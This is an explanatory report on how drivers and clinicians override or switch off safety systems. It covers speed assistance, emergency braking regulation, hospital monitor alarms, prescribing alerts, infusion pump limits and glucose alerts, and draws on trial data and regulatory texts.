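Men overrode the system more than women did (for 9.3% of the distance driven on 30 mph roads, compared with 6.6%), and younger drivers overrode it more than older ones. Drivers who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overrode it more on motorways, but not in town. People driving for their employers overrode it less than private motorists in town and more on motorways. Lai and colleagues noted a tendency for "those who need it most to use it least", and suggested incentives to discourage overriding.

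Drivers also overrode the system more often as they gained experience. The researchers counted overrides in each 500 km of driving and grouped drivers by total distance, so that low-mileage drivers dropping out of the later counts would not distort the trend. Overrides rose in every group, though more slowly among those who drove 5,000 to 5,999 km, and did not level off at any consistent point. These counts do not measure how far drivers travelled during each override.

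The increase may have come from drivers learning how easy it was to disengage the system, since they came to feel more in control of doing so. They don't seem to have turned against it. Their satisfaction dipped in the first month and then rose, and at the end 54% said they would have the system in their own car if its use were voluntary.

When the researchers switched the system off after four months, speeding returned to about its earlier level. The differences between the first and last months were not statistically significant on any type of road. Yet drivers reported a weaker intention to speed at the end than at the start.

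### Careful drivers may speed up

Average speed across a group can fall even when some drivers go faster. In a trial in Ghent, Belgium, which Vlassenroot and colleagues reported in 2007, the accelerator pedal pushed back when the car reached the speed limit. Some drivers who had seldom sped before began to drive right at the limit instead of safely below it, and their average speed rose. They seem to have used the pedal's resistance as a cue for how fast to go.

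Lai and colleagues did not see drivers speed up overall. Speeding fell in their trial, while the spread of speeds below the limit stayed much the same. But they pooled the drivers for that comparison, so they could have missed a few who sped up.

An override rate would not capture this effect, since a driver who speeds up from 44 to 50 km/h in a 50 zone never uses the override. Driving at the limit may be harmless on an empty dual carriageway but too fast on a narrow street with parked cars.

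### How a car can be 91% accurate and wrong at one sign in four

Some overrides happen because the system has the speed limit wrong. In June 2026, Thatcham Research published road tests of three cars in Britain. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports that the worst car showed the correct limit for 91.3% of the distance, just enough to meet the EU's 90% requirement. Thatcham also checked the display each time the limit changed, and the same car was right for only 74.3% of those changes. Auto Express, a British car magazine, identified it as the MG ZS. The best car was right for 98.39% of the distance and 90.3% of the changes.

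A short journey shows how both figures can be true. Suppose a car drives 30 km of motorway under a single limit, which it reads correctly, then 20 km of town roads where the limit changes 19 times. It misses five of those changes and shows the wrong limit for 800 metres each time, until the next sign corrects it.

- **By distance:** it is wrong for 4 km out of 50, so its accuracy is 46/50, or 92%.
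- **By event:** it gets 15 of 20 limits right, counting the motorway's as one, so its accuracy is 75%.

The motorway stretch accounts for 60% of the distance but only 5% of the events. This car would also meet the EU's separate requirement of 80% accuracy on each type of road, because it identifies the speed limit correctly for 16 of the 20 km in town.

The event-based figure is probably closer to what a driver notices, because people are most likely to check the display just after passing a sign, when they know what it should show. Neither figure measures how many errors cause nuisance alerts. A car that wrongly shows 30 in a 50 zone warns or slows a driver who is obeying the law, while one that wrongly shows 50 in a 30 zone fails to warn when it should. Designers who want fewer unnecessary overrides need to count these two kinds of error separately.

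Some errors were easy to prevent. All the cars displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, and Thatcham saw several instances of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. If the cruise control follows such a reading, the car may brake or accelerate sharply. Yousif Al-Ani, the Thatcham engineer, recommended filtering out limits that are not legal in the country where the car is being driven.

Al-Ani told Auto Express that this inaccuracy is "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off", but Thatcham tested the displays and didn't study drivers. In the Which? survey, most owners who switched off speed assistance felt they didn't need it. The British trial also casts some doubt on Al-Ani's explanation, because drivers overrode the system most on motorways, where the limit rarely changes and a car has few chances to get it wrong. Better accuracy would remove one good reason for overriding but wouldn't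 affect people who want to drive faster.

Regulators have considered counting events. ETSC's comments on the 2020 draft refer to an event-based requirement, but the road test the Commission adopted counts only distance. A separate test checks whether the car recognises individual numerical signs. Euro NCAP's draft protocol (2024) offered equal points for accuracy above 80% by distance and above 80% by event. Thatcham's results would have earned the MG only the distance points.

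### Can information reduce overriding?

If many overrides are a choice, persuasion might reduce them. Rowe, Maurice-Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding intentions to override Intelligent Speed Assistance prior to widespread availability*, surveyed 121 people at a British university. Only six of them regularly drove a car with any kind of speed assistance. The respondents' reasons for overriding were either about control and safety, such as avoiding a crash, or about driving faster, to overtake slow cars or arrive sooner.

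The British trial suggests that drivers override the system more often to speed than to handle emergencies, since emergencies can hardly explain overriding on one motorway kilometre in six. A campaign against overriding would therefore have to distinguish between the two motives, because drivers who hesitate to override in a real emergency could be worse off.

Özkan, Rowe and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing drivers’ intentions to use Intelligent speed Assistance*, ran a randomised trial with 1,029 drivers whose usual car did not have the system. About half saw a leaflet and a short animation about the system's benefits, while the others saw similar material about checking the oil. All then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to turn on a version that slows the car.

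| When asked | Speed assistance material | Oil material | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 5.22 | 4.49 | 0.73 |
| After one week | 4.83 | 4.18 | 0.65 |
| After one month | 4.62 | 4.08 | 0.54 |

The effect was small to medium and lost about a quarter of its size in a month. That is respectable for a single leaflet and video, but the trial measured participants' intention to turn the system on in an imagined car, not their use of the override. In the earlier trial on the road, drivers' stated intention to speed explained only 11% of the variation in how much they sped. European cars also start with the system on, so the relevant behaviours are whether drivers leave it on and how often they override it.

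The leaflet and video, which stressed that drivers could override the system, worked best against the belief that speed assistance takes control away from the driver. Average agreement with that belief was 3.42 among people who saw them and 4.88 among people who saw the oil material instead, the largest difference for any belief. In a related University of Sheffield project, summarised in Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Promoting Intelligent Speed Assistance to Reduce UK Road Traffic Crashes* (2025), the organisations interviewed regarded an override as a condition of making the system compulsory. The override somewhat reduces compliance on the road, but it also seems to make drivers more willing to have the system on at all.

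To test whether a message or a design reduces overriding, researchers would need to randomly assign drivers to different versions and log their use of the override. Carmakers could do this more cheaply than universities because their cars already have to generate the relevant data.

### The figures that carmakers must report

Article 4 of the European Commission's rules requires manufacturers to report the overall shares of driving with speed assistance off and with it overridden. They must also give the switched-off share separately for the sound, the vibration, the pedal resistance and the speed control, and report the average time between the system coming on and the driver switching it off.

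These figures would cover ordinary owners rather than volunteers and could answer questions the trials left open. A short average time before deactivation would suggest that many drivers routinely switch the system off when they set out, and a longer one that particular roads make it annoying. Comparing the sound with the stiffer pedal would also test ETSC's prediction, although customers may also differ between carmakers. The comparison would be limited to deactivation, because manufacturers need not break down overrides by type of feedback.

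National approval authorities had to combine the data and send it to the Commission in July 2024, then at least every six months for two years. The last delivery was therefore due around July 2026. Article 4 doesn't require anyone to publish the results, and if the Commission has released them, they are not easy to find.

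## What limits a driver's power to override emergency braking?

Almost every journey includes something that triggers speed assistance, and lane warnings can go off several times in one trip. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a collision seems imminent and the driver has not responded, so someone may own a car for years without the system ever braking.

When emergency braking activates, the driver has almost no time to think. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) sets international rules for these systems in cars and vans. When a car is going too fast to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, the regulation requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before braking starts, provided the system can predict the collision that early. The system must then command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h can pass the test if it slows to 35 km/h by the time it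 hits. Slowing that much at 5 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds, so the impact comes just over two seconds after the warning. That is too little time to find a setting in a menu, so drivers need a much quicker way to interrupt the braking than switching the system off.

### What the UN regulation lets drivers do

Cars approved under the regulation must let the driver interrupt both the warning and the braking with a "positive action" that shows awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator, steering or using the indicator. Each manufacturer gives the testers a list of the actions that count in its cars. The awareness condition matters because a distracted driver may already have a foot on the accelerator. If light pressure were enough, the brakes would release for the drivers who most need them. But a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will also floor it, and the car can't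 easily distinguish this mistake from a deliberate override.

Manufacturers do not have to give drivers an off switch for emergency braking, whereas European law requires one for speed assistance. If they do fit one, it must take at least two deliberate actions to use, so that a driver cannot switch the system off by brushing against a button. The switch must also not work above 10 km/h, the speed from which the system must be able to brake for other cars. A driver who feels the car brake needlessly at 100 km/h therefore has to slow almost to a stop before switching the system off.

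If a driver switches emergency braking off, it must come back on at the next ignition cycle. This protects the next person to drive the car and prevents a driver from leaving the system off for months after one bad experience. A warning light stays on while the system is off. The car may also switch the system off automatically in situations the manufacturer has listed for the testers, such as a car wash or a tow, but must restore it as soon as the situation ends.

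These conditions, including the 10 km/h limit, come from the original text, which took effect in January 2020. The regulation has since reached a second series of amendments, and later series may differ in detail. The United Nations' *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), the official Spanish text, includes changes in force since September 2023. In 2024, American regulators still described the UN scheme as requiring two deliberate actions and a reset at each ignition.

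The introduction to the regulation also says that false warnings and false braking on real roads should not be bad enough to make drivers want the system off. The detailed requirements tell manufacturers to avoid braking where the driver would not recognise an impending collision. Basing that standard partly on what a driver can perceive makes sense if the aim is to keep people from switching the system off, because a driver may find a correct intervention as irritating as a false one when the reason for it was never visible.

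### Losing emergency braking through another control

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Drivers sometimes switch it off, for example to let the wheels spin when the car is stuck in snow, and in some cars this also switches off emergency braking. Because the car switches off emergency braking by itself, the UN regulation treats this as automatic deactivation, and the two-action condition for a manual switch does not apply.

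Proposal GRVA/2026/22 would close that gap. UNECE's *UN R152* (2026) summarises it as requiring drivers to take at least two deliberate actions wherever switching off stability control also switches off emergency braking. UNECE is the UN commission that hosts work on these vehicle rules, and GRVA is its working party on automated vehicles. The proposal, dated April 2026 and then under formal review, would amend the original text and the first series of amendments. It followed a paper of editorial corrections that Australia introduced in January, which suggests that the proposal's sponsor saw the gap as an oversight.

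Requiring a second press makes accidental deactivation less likely, but drivers may still not realize that they are turning off emergency braking along with stability control. Someone freeing a car from snow could press twice while thinking only of the wheels. The warning light helps, although it comes on after the driver has made the choice. A more direct solution would be to separate the two functions wherever emergency braking can work safely without stability control.

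The link can also mislead researchers. One who checks only the emergency braking setting could find it on and not learn that the driver regularly loses emergency braking by pressing the stability control button.

### The American ban on a dedicated off switch

In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, issued a stricter standard, FMVSS 127. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* explains that carmakers may not fit a control whose sole function is to switch off emergency braking. The only exception is for police vehicles, because officers sometimes use their cars to disable a suspect's vehicle or to drive in tight formation as escorts.

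| | UN Regulation 152 (2020 text) | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated off switch | Optional; at least two actions, and not above 10 km/h | Banned, except for police |
| Automatic deactivation | In situations the manufacturer lists | Where braking or sensing may be unsafe, such as with a trailer or snowplough |
| Return to on | Next ignition cycle, or when the situation ends | Next ignition cycle, except in low-range four-wheel drive |
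| Loss through stability control | Two actions proposed in 2026 | Manufacturer decides whether to link them |
| Speeds at which it must work against vehicles | At least 10 to 60 km/h | Above 10 and below 145 km/h |

NHTSA said that nobody had shown a safety need for a dedicated switch to turn off emergency braking, or explained why such a switch would not reduce the system's benefits. It cited IIHS estimates that emergency braking cuts front-to-rear crashes by 50%, and that versions with pedestrian detection cut pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. Those estimates date from 2020 and 2022, so they describe older systems. If the 50% estimate still holds, a driver who switches the system off roughly doubles the chance of running into the vehicle ahead.

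Carmakers, suppliers and dealers objected to banning deactivation. Honda and NADA, the dealers' association, argued that a ban could lead to substantially more false braking. NADA also cited a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their emergency braking. ASC, a suppliers' group, called emergency braking an "assist function" that a responsible driver should be able to switch off. NHTSA rejected that description and replied that an off switch would not solve an engineering problem.

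A switch that turns off emergency braking can spare a driver the consequences of a bad sensor, although, as NHTSA points out, it does not improve the sensor. MEMA, another suppliers' group, said that many drivers can currently disable the system where particular objects or structures predictably trigger it by mistake. Under the American standard, a driver who passes such a structure on the way to work would have to wait for the manufacturer to fix the problem.

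The performance the standard requires may matter more than the missing switch. In NHTSA's track tests, cars must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 100 km/h. Honda, Nissan and others said this would make cars brake earlier, when the driver might still be able to steer round the obstacle. Earlier braking is based on less evidence that a crash is coming, so cars will brake more often in situations that would have resolved themselves. The standard includes two tests for false braking, but they can cover only a small part of the situations cars meet on the road.

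The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' association, also objected that a driver who wants emergency braking off, and has no switch for it, may turn off stability control in a car where that disables both systems. NHTSA replied that manufacturers choose whether to link the two and that emergency braking would come back on the next time the car was started anyway. That limits how long the driver is exposed, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because the ban on a separate switch would still have led the driver to make that journey without either system.

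In November 2024, NHTSA (2024) refused the manufacturers' request to allow an off switch. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) quotes the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, as saying the decision would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The Alliance sued in January 2025. The court suspended the case the next month at the government's request, and it was still suspended in April 2026.

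On 24 November 2026, the regulator proposed extending the compliance deadline for major carmakers by two years, to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites slow technical progress, especially at high speed and in low light, and asks for data on false braking. The announcement mentions no change to the ban on off switches. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension an "unnecessary delay".

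American carmakers may therefore go on selling cars with a dedicated switch for turning off automatic emergency braking for several years. Nearly all new cars there already have the system because 20 manufacturers have met a voluntary commitment, described in IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The commitment's braking requirement is much weaker than that of FMVSS 127. A car can qualify by slowing at least 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and the other at 25 mph.

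### How often do cars brake for nothing?

In September 2025, France told the UN working party that its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports about emergency braking. UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) records that France also cited a fatal crash in Paris. OICA, the international carmakers' association, replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator. It noted that the car in Paris was travelling at 140 km/h in urban conditions, and questioned whether the braking rules were the main cause.

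OICA's answer works for a driver who understands within a second that the car is braking by mistake. A driver who has never felt the system act may not know that the accelerator cancels it, and pressing the accelerator feels odd when the car has just braked as if to avoid a crash. Emergency braking is so rare that drivers get no practice in overriding it, whereas drivers in the British speed trial overrode their system more often as they gained experience.

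Hundreds of reports show that the problem is real, but working out how common it is would require knowing how far the cars had travelled and how many drivers never reported an incident. Even with full recordings, engineers can struggle to classify an intervention. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, point out that a simulation can run the same scene with and without the braking and compare the results. On a real road, engineers see only what happened with the braking, so if no crash follows, it can be hard to tell whether the braking prevented one or there was no danger.

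Drivers may care more about how often false braking happens than about what share of interventions are false. Suppose a system brakes correctly once in 500,000 miles and falsely once in 50,000. Ten of every eleven interventions are then false, but someone driving 12,000 miles a year would experience a false one only about every four years. A lane system with a much smaller share of false interventions could still annoy its owner more if it intervened falsely every day.

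Besides annoying the driver, a false intervention on a motorway can startle them and force drivers behind to brake hard, so a rate of false interventions that drivers accept may still be too high for safety.

Germany's paper at the same meeting, *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (UNECE, 2025), proposes expanding the systems to address pedestrians at night and people in a vehicle's blind spot, and linking them with controls that counter pressing the wrong pedal. The German and French requests conflict unless sensors improve, since a car that reacts to fainter signs of a pedestrian will also react to more shadows. Countering pedal errors could also limit the driver's ability to override braking, because a system that blocks a mistaken stamp on the accelerator might also block a deliberate one.

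A new UN group will have to reconcile them. According to UNECE's *AEBS2 informal group status report to GRVA*, the group first met in April 2026, chaired by Germany and Japan, and plans to investigate false braking before formally submitting new text in September 2028.

### Do drivers accept it, or can they just not keep it off?

Drivers might leave emergency braking on because it seldom bothers them, or because many cars give them no way to keep it off. The American dealership counts favour the first explanation, since few drivers had the system off even in cars that let them keep it off.

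There are other possible reasons besides rarity. In some of those cars, the collision system was harder to switch off than the lane system. Drivers may also value crash protection more than help with lane position, or may not know their car has the collision system.

In European cars, a reset that turns emergency braking back on at every start shortens each deactivation but does not stop drivers from wanting to switch it off. Many of the British owners in the Which? survey sometimes switched the system off, although at least some of their cars had this reset.

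A carmaker could better test whether false braking leads drivers to switch off emergency braking by releasing a software update that reduces it. The owners, cars and switch would stay the same, so if drivers then switched the system off less often, the update would be the likely reason. This test would no longer be possible in new cars sold in the United States under FMVSS 127, because nearly all of them would have the system on regardless of what their drivers thought of it. Regulators would have to look for dissatisfaction in complaints, in how often drivers switch off stability control, and in cars that arrive for service with a covered sensor.

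## What do clinicians and patients do when most alarms need no action?

Emergency braking in cars rarely activates, but an intensive care nurse may face an alarm every minute or two. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU*, an audit of one intensive care unit, counted 600,452 alarms from bedside monitors in 31 days. The monitors track signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and raise an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Each occupied bed averaged about 980 alarms a day, or one every 88 seconds, and staff acted on 5% of all alarms.

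Ordinary wards have fewer alarms. Children's wards average 42 to 155 alarms a day per monitored patient, according to *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, and 9% to 25% of patients cause most of them.

The share of alarms that need action also varies by setting. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, which covers research up to April 2015, gives ranges of 1% to 26% for adult intensive care, 20% to 36% for adult wards and 3% to 13% for children's intensive care. The one study of a children's ward found 1%. Some of this variation comes from differing definitions. The audit counted the alarms that staff acted on, so an alarm they should have answered but missed would count as needing no action.

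Bonafide, Lin and colleagues avoided that problem by filming. Their 2015 paper, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, reported on 210 hours of video from a children's hospital. Reviewers called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's state, and actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were valid but only 13% were actionable. For heart-rate alarms, the figures were 95% and 1%. More accurate sensors would hardly reduce those heart-rate alarms, because nearly all of them correctly reported a change that needed no response. On the ordinary ward, only 39% of alarms were valid, so better sensors could help more there.

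Even alarms for dangerous conditions usually need no action. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from 461 adults in intensive care. Of these, 3,861 were for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and the systematic review lists only 0.3% of them as actionable.

### Do needless alarms slow nurses down?

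*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites the international standard for medical alarms, which defines alarm fatigue as a desensitisation of staff associated with late, inadequate, inappropriate or missing responses to alarms. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in serious alarm-related incidents. But when Bonafide and colleagues began their study, they found little hospital data showing that alarm fatigue existed.

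In one study, nurses took a median of 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, when an alarm went off with no clinician present. In both places, they took longer to respond when the patient had set off more needless alarms in the previous two hours.

Fatigue could explain this, but so could good judgement. A nurse who has checked a child after 40 needless alarms has reason to expect the next one to be needless too. Nurses also had little else to go on, because the text message the hospital's alarm system sent to their phones contained only the room number and the word "monitor". Workload is a third possible explanation, since a patient with many alarms may also need more care. The sample was too small to separate these explanations.

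The systematic review found only one other study that linked the number of alarms to response time. On an adult ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses took 58 seconds to respond for the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds for those with the fewest. They found no link between response time and false alarms, so the slower responses fit a workload explanation at least as well as alarm fatigue.

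Bonafide's group later filmed 38 nurses for 551 hours. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* gives response times of 1.2 minutes for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of the shift. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to needless alarms might matter more than exposure in the previous few hours. If so, a few quiet hours would do little to restore a nurse's attention.

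Training and reminders seem to help nurses respond somewhat better, but they don't remove the needless alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classed 61% of nurses' responses in intensive care as ineffective, for example because they silenced an alarm without looking for its cause. After the nurses received a manual, the share was 53%. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, a controlled study from 2026, response times fell by 15% to 23% among nurses who used a reminder of their training.

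### What happens when hospitals cut the alarms

Hospitals can reduce alarms by widening the limits that trigger them, or by adding a delay so that brief dips don't trigger them. The clearest evidence on limits comes from a 1997 randomised trial in a recovery room, described in the systematic review. Monitors set to sound when blood oxygen fell to 85%, instead of the standard 90%, produced 61% fewer alarms. But genuine low oxygen lasting more than a minute became more common, at 6% compared with 2%. Some of the alarms that the new limit removed had presumably been useful because they prompted nurses to act before oxygen fell further.

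The researchers also calculated that a 15-second delay would have cut alarms by a similar amount, but it would also have delayed the detection of sudden, severe falls in oxygen. Fifteen seconds is short compared with the minutes that nurses took to respond in the filmed study. However, staff in a recovery room may be closer at hand, and the trial did not test the delay on patients.

Programmes that combined several changes achieved larger reductions. One children's ward used wider limits, delays and daily electrode changes, and took children off monitors promptly when they no longer needed them. Alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day, and the ward reported no missed deterioration. A cardiac unit cut audible alarms by 89% without an increase in adverse events. Each study compared a single hospital before and after the change, and serious harm is rare enough that the studies could have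 missed a small increase. The review's results cover alarm counts and some safety outcomes but not response times, so they can't show whether nurses responded faster to the remaining alarms.

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review of nine intensive care studies, associates alarm programmes with fewer alarms and less reported fatigue, but notes that researchers rarely measured patient outcomes.

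Basic maintenance can prevent some nuisance alarms. In the hospital unit studied in *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, 71.5% of alarms concerned the equipment, most often a detached lead or oxygen probe. Of the alarms about patients, only 1.9% came from monitors whose limit differed from the preset value. Staff could adjust the limits but seldom did, much as most car owners left optional settings at their factory defaults.

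A randomised trial has also tested reducing the use of mobilisation alarms, which go off when a patient at risk of falling leaves a bed or chair. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* found that wards that used fewer alarms did no worse on falls, within the margin the researchers had set, than wards that carried on as usual. The trial could not establish whether this was also true of removing the alarms completely.

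### How many prescribing overrides are wrong?

The early benchmark for override rates in prescribing software is *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), which reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

Recent reviews give similar figures. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and estimated that physicians overrode 90% of drug interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the rate at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Because the rates vary so much, neither average predicts the rate at a particular hospital well.

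As with the Seoul alerts, these rates don't show how often doctors were wrong. For *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues collected expert reviewers' judgements of overrides from studies published up to 2019.

| Type of alert | Share of alerts overridden | Share of those overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
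| Interaction between drugs | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |

The figures for allergy alerts suggest that hospitals could safely drop many of them, since reviewers usually agreed with doctors' decisions to override them. The alerts about older patients are harder to interpret. In one group of intensive care units, doctors overrode only 2.3% of them, and reviewers approved of 14.3% of those overrides. When doctors accept nearly every alert, reviewers may disapprove of most of the few overrides even though the alert is working well.

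In a later review, O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of interaction alert overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Both the alerts and the reviewers' criteria differ between hospitals. Some reasons doctors give, such as "will monitor", are also hard to judge without knowing whether the doctor then monitored the patient.

### Harm after an override

Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined harm, and all five reported more of it after inappropriate overrides. In one, a study of six intensive care units, possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Most of these injuries were only possibly due to the drug.

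*High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) covers about 16,000 interaction alerts in a newly installed system. Clinicians overrode nearly 96% of them. They also overrode 87% of the alerts for the most severe interactions, which had previously counted as hard stops. Reviewers judged only one of the 193 overrides of these most severe alerts appropriate, compared with 69% in a sample of overrides of other high-priority alerts.

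The study judged 45% of the overrides it reviewed appropriate, but this understates how often doctors' overrides were appropriate overall. The reviewers examined all 193 of the most severe cases but only 371 of the roughly 15,000 others. If each kind were weighted by how often it occurred, about two thirds of the overrides would be appropriate. That average would hide the most severe cases, which matter most and in which nearly every override was wrong.

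When patients received the drug after an override, injuries followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. Even an appropriate override can end in harm, for example when a doctor has no safer drug to offer. The researchers found no injury after most inappropriate overrides.

These comparisons don't prove that heeding the alerts would have prevented the injuries, because patients whose doctors override wrongly may also be sicker. Studies that compare care with and without the alerts are a better test. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight such studies, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed. The odds of the targeted injuries were 14% lower with alerts, but the uncertainty range was from 44%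 lower to 34% higher, so the alerts may have prevented some harm or none. Deaths were too rare to compare reliably.

### Why hospitals can't just switch off the unpopular alerts

In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs found that switching off interaction alerts across a whole hospital was problematic, even though doctors often overrode them, because physicians differed in what they knew about the drugs and departments differed in which patients they routinely monitored. A doctor in one department may need an alert that a specialist in another never needs.

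Making alerts more specific is one alternative. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes a warning about common painkillers that appeared only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%, which is low for this field. The override rate was 57% in rheumatology and 4% in emergency care.

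The patient's history mattered even more. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that patients who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again. Past tolerance is fair evidence about an allergy but weaker evidence about harm that builds up over time.

Hospitals can also vary how strongly an alert intervenes. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's system intercepted 97% of problem prescriptions at its mandatory level, 54% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. The levels also dealt with different problems, so the forcefulness of the alert doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, reminders that stop so few problem prescriptions do little except add to the messages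 on doctors' screens.

### Soft and hard dose limits on infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a rate that a nurse programs. A "smart" pump checks that rate against a drug library, a customisable list of drugs with dose limits for each clinical area. According to *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the limits can be soft or hard, and a nurse can override a soft limit by confirming the dose. Some pumps also warn when a nurse changes the rate by more than a set percentage in one step.

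The largest recent count, by Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020. The pumps gave about one alert for every three infusions run through the drug library. On average, nurses and other clinicians overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of warnings about sudden changes.

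All the researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. They could not tell from the data whether an override was appropriate, though many probably were. For example, a nurse who raises a dose in large steps on a doctor's instructions may trigger the sudden-change warning every time.

The study also reports nearly 426,000 "good catches", alerts after which someone reprogrammed the pump, and attributes 68% of them to hard limits. That share may be inflated, because Souza and colleagues counted every hard-limit alert as a catch, although a nurse who meets a hard limit can also leave the drug library and run the pump in basic mode, without dose limits. Nurses changed the programme after about one in 28 soft-limit or sudden-change alerts, which left them free to continue.

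Basic mode is a deactivation that lasts for one infusion, so the override rate misses it. In Souza and colleagues' data, clinicians ran about 4% of infusions this way. Other hospitals report more:

- In newborn care, *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* found that nurses ran 11% to 16% of infusions outside the library, partly because it lacked many of the fluids they used.
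- *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (2026) reports that library use was about 65% to 80% in the first year, which leaves 20% to 35% outside it.
- *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* describes a hospital where six intensive care units reached 100% library use after pharmacists and nurses began to see bypasses in real time. Other departments bypassed the library 34% of the time.

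At least some of this bypassing happens because of faults in the library. That last hospital found that some of its limits were too strict and revised them. Adding the missing fluids would also give nurses less reason to leave the library, whereas banning basic mode would leave them with no way to give a fluid that the library doesn't list.

Getting nurses to use the library doesn't make them heed its alerts. Hospitals with at least 95% library use had an override rate of 96.3%, and the rest had 96.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Dose limits also can't catch every mistake. The ECLIPSE paper cites a check of infusions across one hospital that found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs. The researchers estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of those errors. A limit catches a dose ten times too high but lets through a wrong number that would be normal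 for another patient.

### Glucose alarms at home

People with diabetes use some of the same kinds of devices without a nurse. A continuous glucose monitor measures glucose with a sensor under the skin and often sends the readings to a phone app, which warns the user when glucose is too high or too low. Low glucose can cause confusion or unconsciousness.

Apps for diabetes devices let users choose which alerts to receive, how often, and whether they come as sound, vibration or text. Some have one alarm that users can't switch off. The app for Dexcom's G6 sensor, for example, let patients switch off the ordinary high and low alerts, which may need no action, but not the "urgent low" alarm at 55 mg/dL (3.1 mmol/L), which nearly always requires it. Which alarms users can switch off differs between products.

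A fixed alarm guarantees only that the app will try to alert the user, because the phone has settings of its own. In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration warned of reports that people using glucose monitors, insulin pumps and automated insulin systems had not received or heard alerts from their phones. FDA (2025) lists several causes:

- **Phone settings:** the user has turned on "do not disturb" or a focus mode, has not given the app permission to send notifications, or has left the app unused until the phone put it into "deep sleep".
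- **New accessories:** wireless earphones or a car's audio system change the alert volume or stop the alert from reaching the user.
- **Software updates:** the phone installs a new operating system that the medical app doesn't support.

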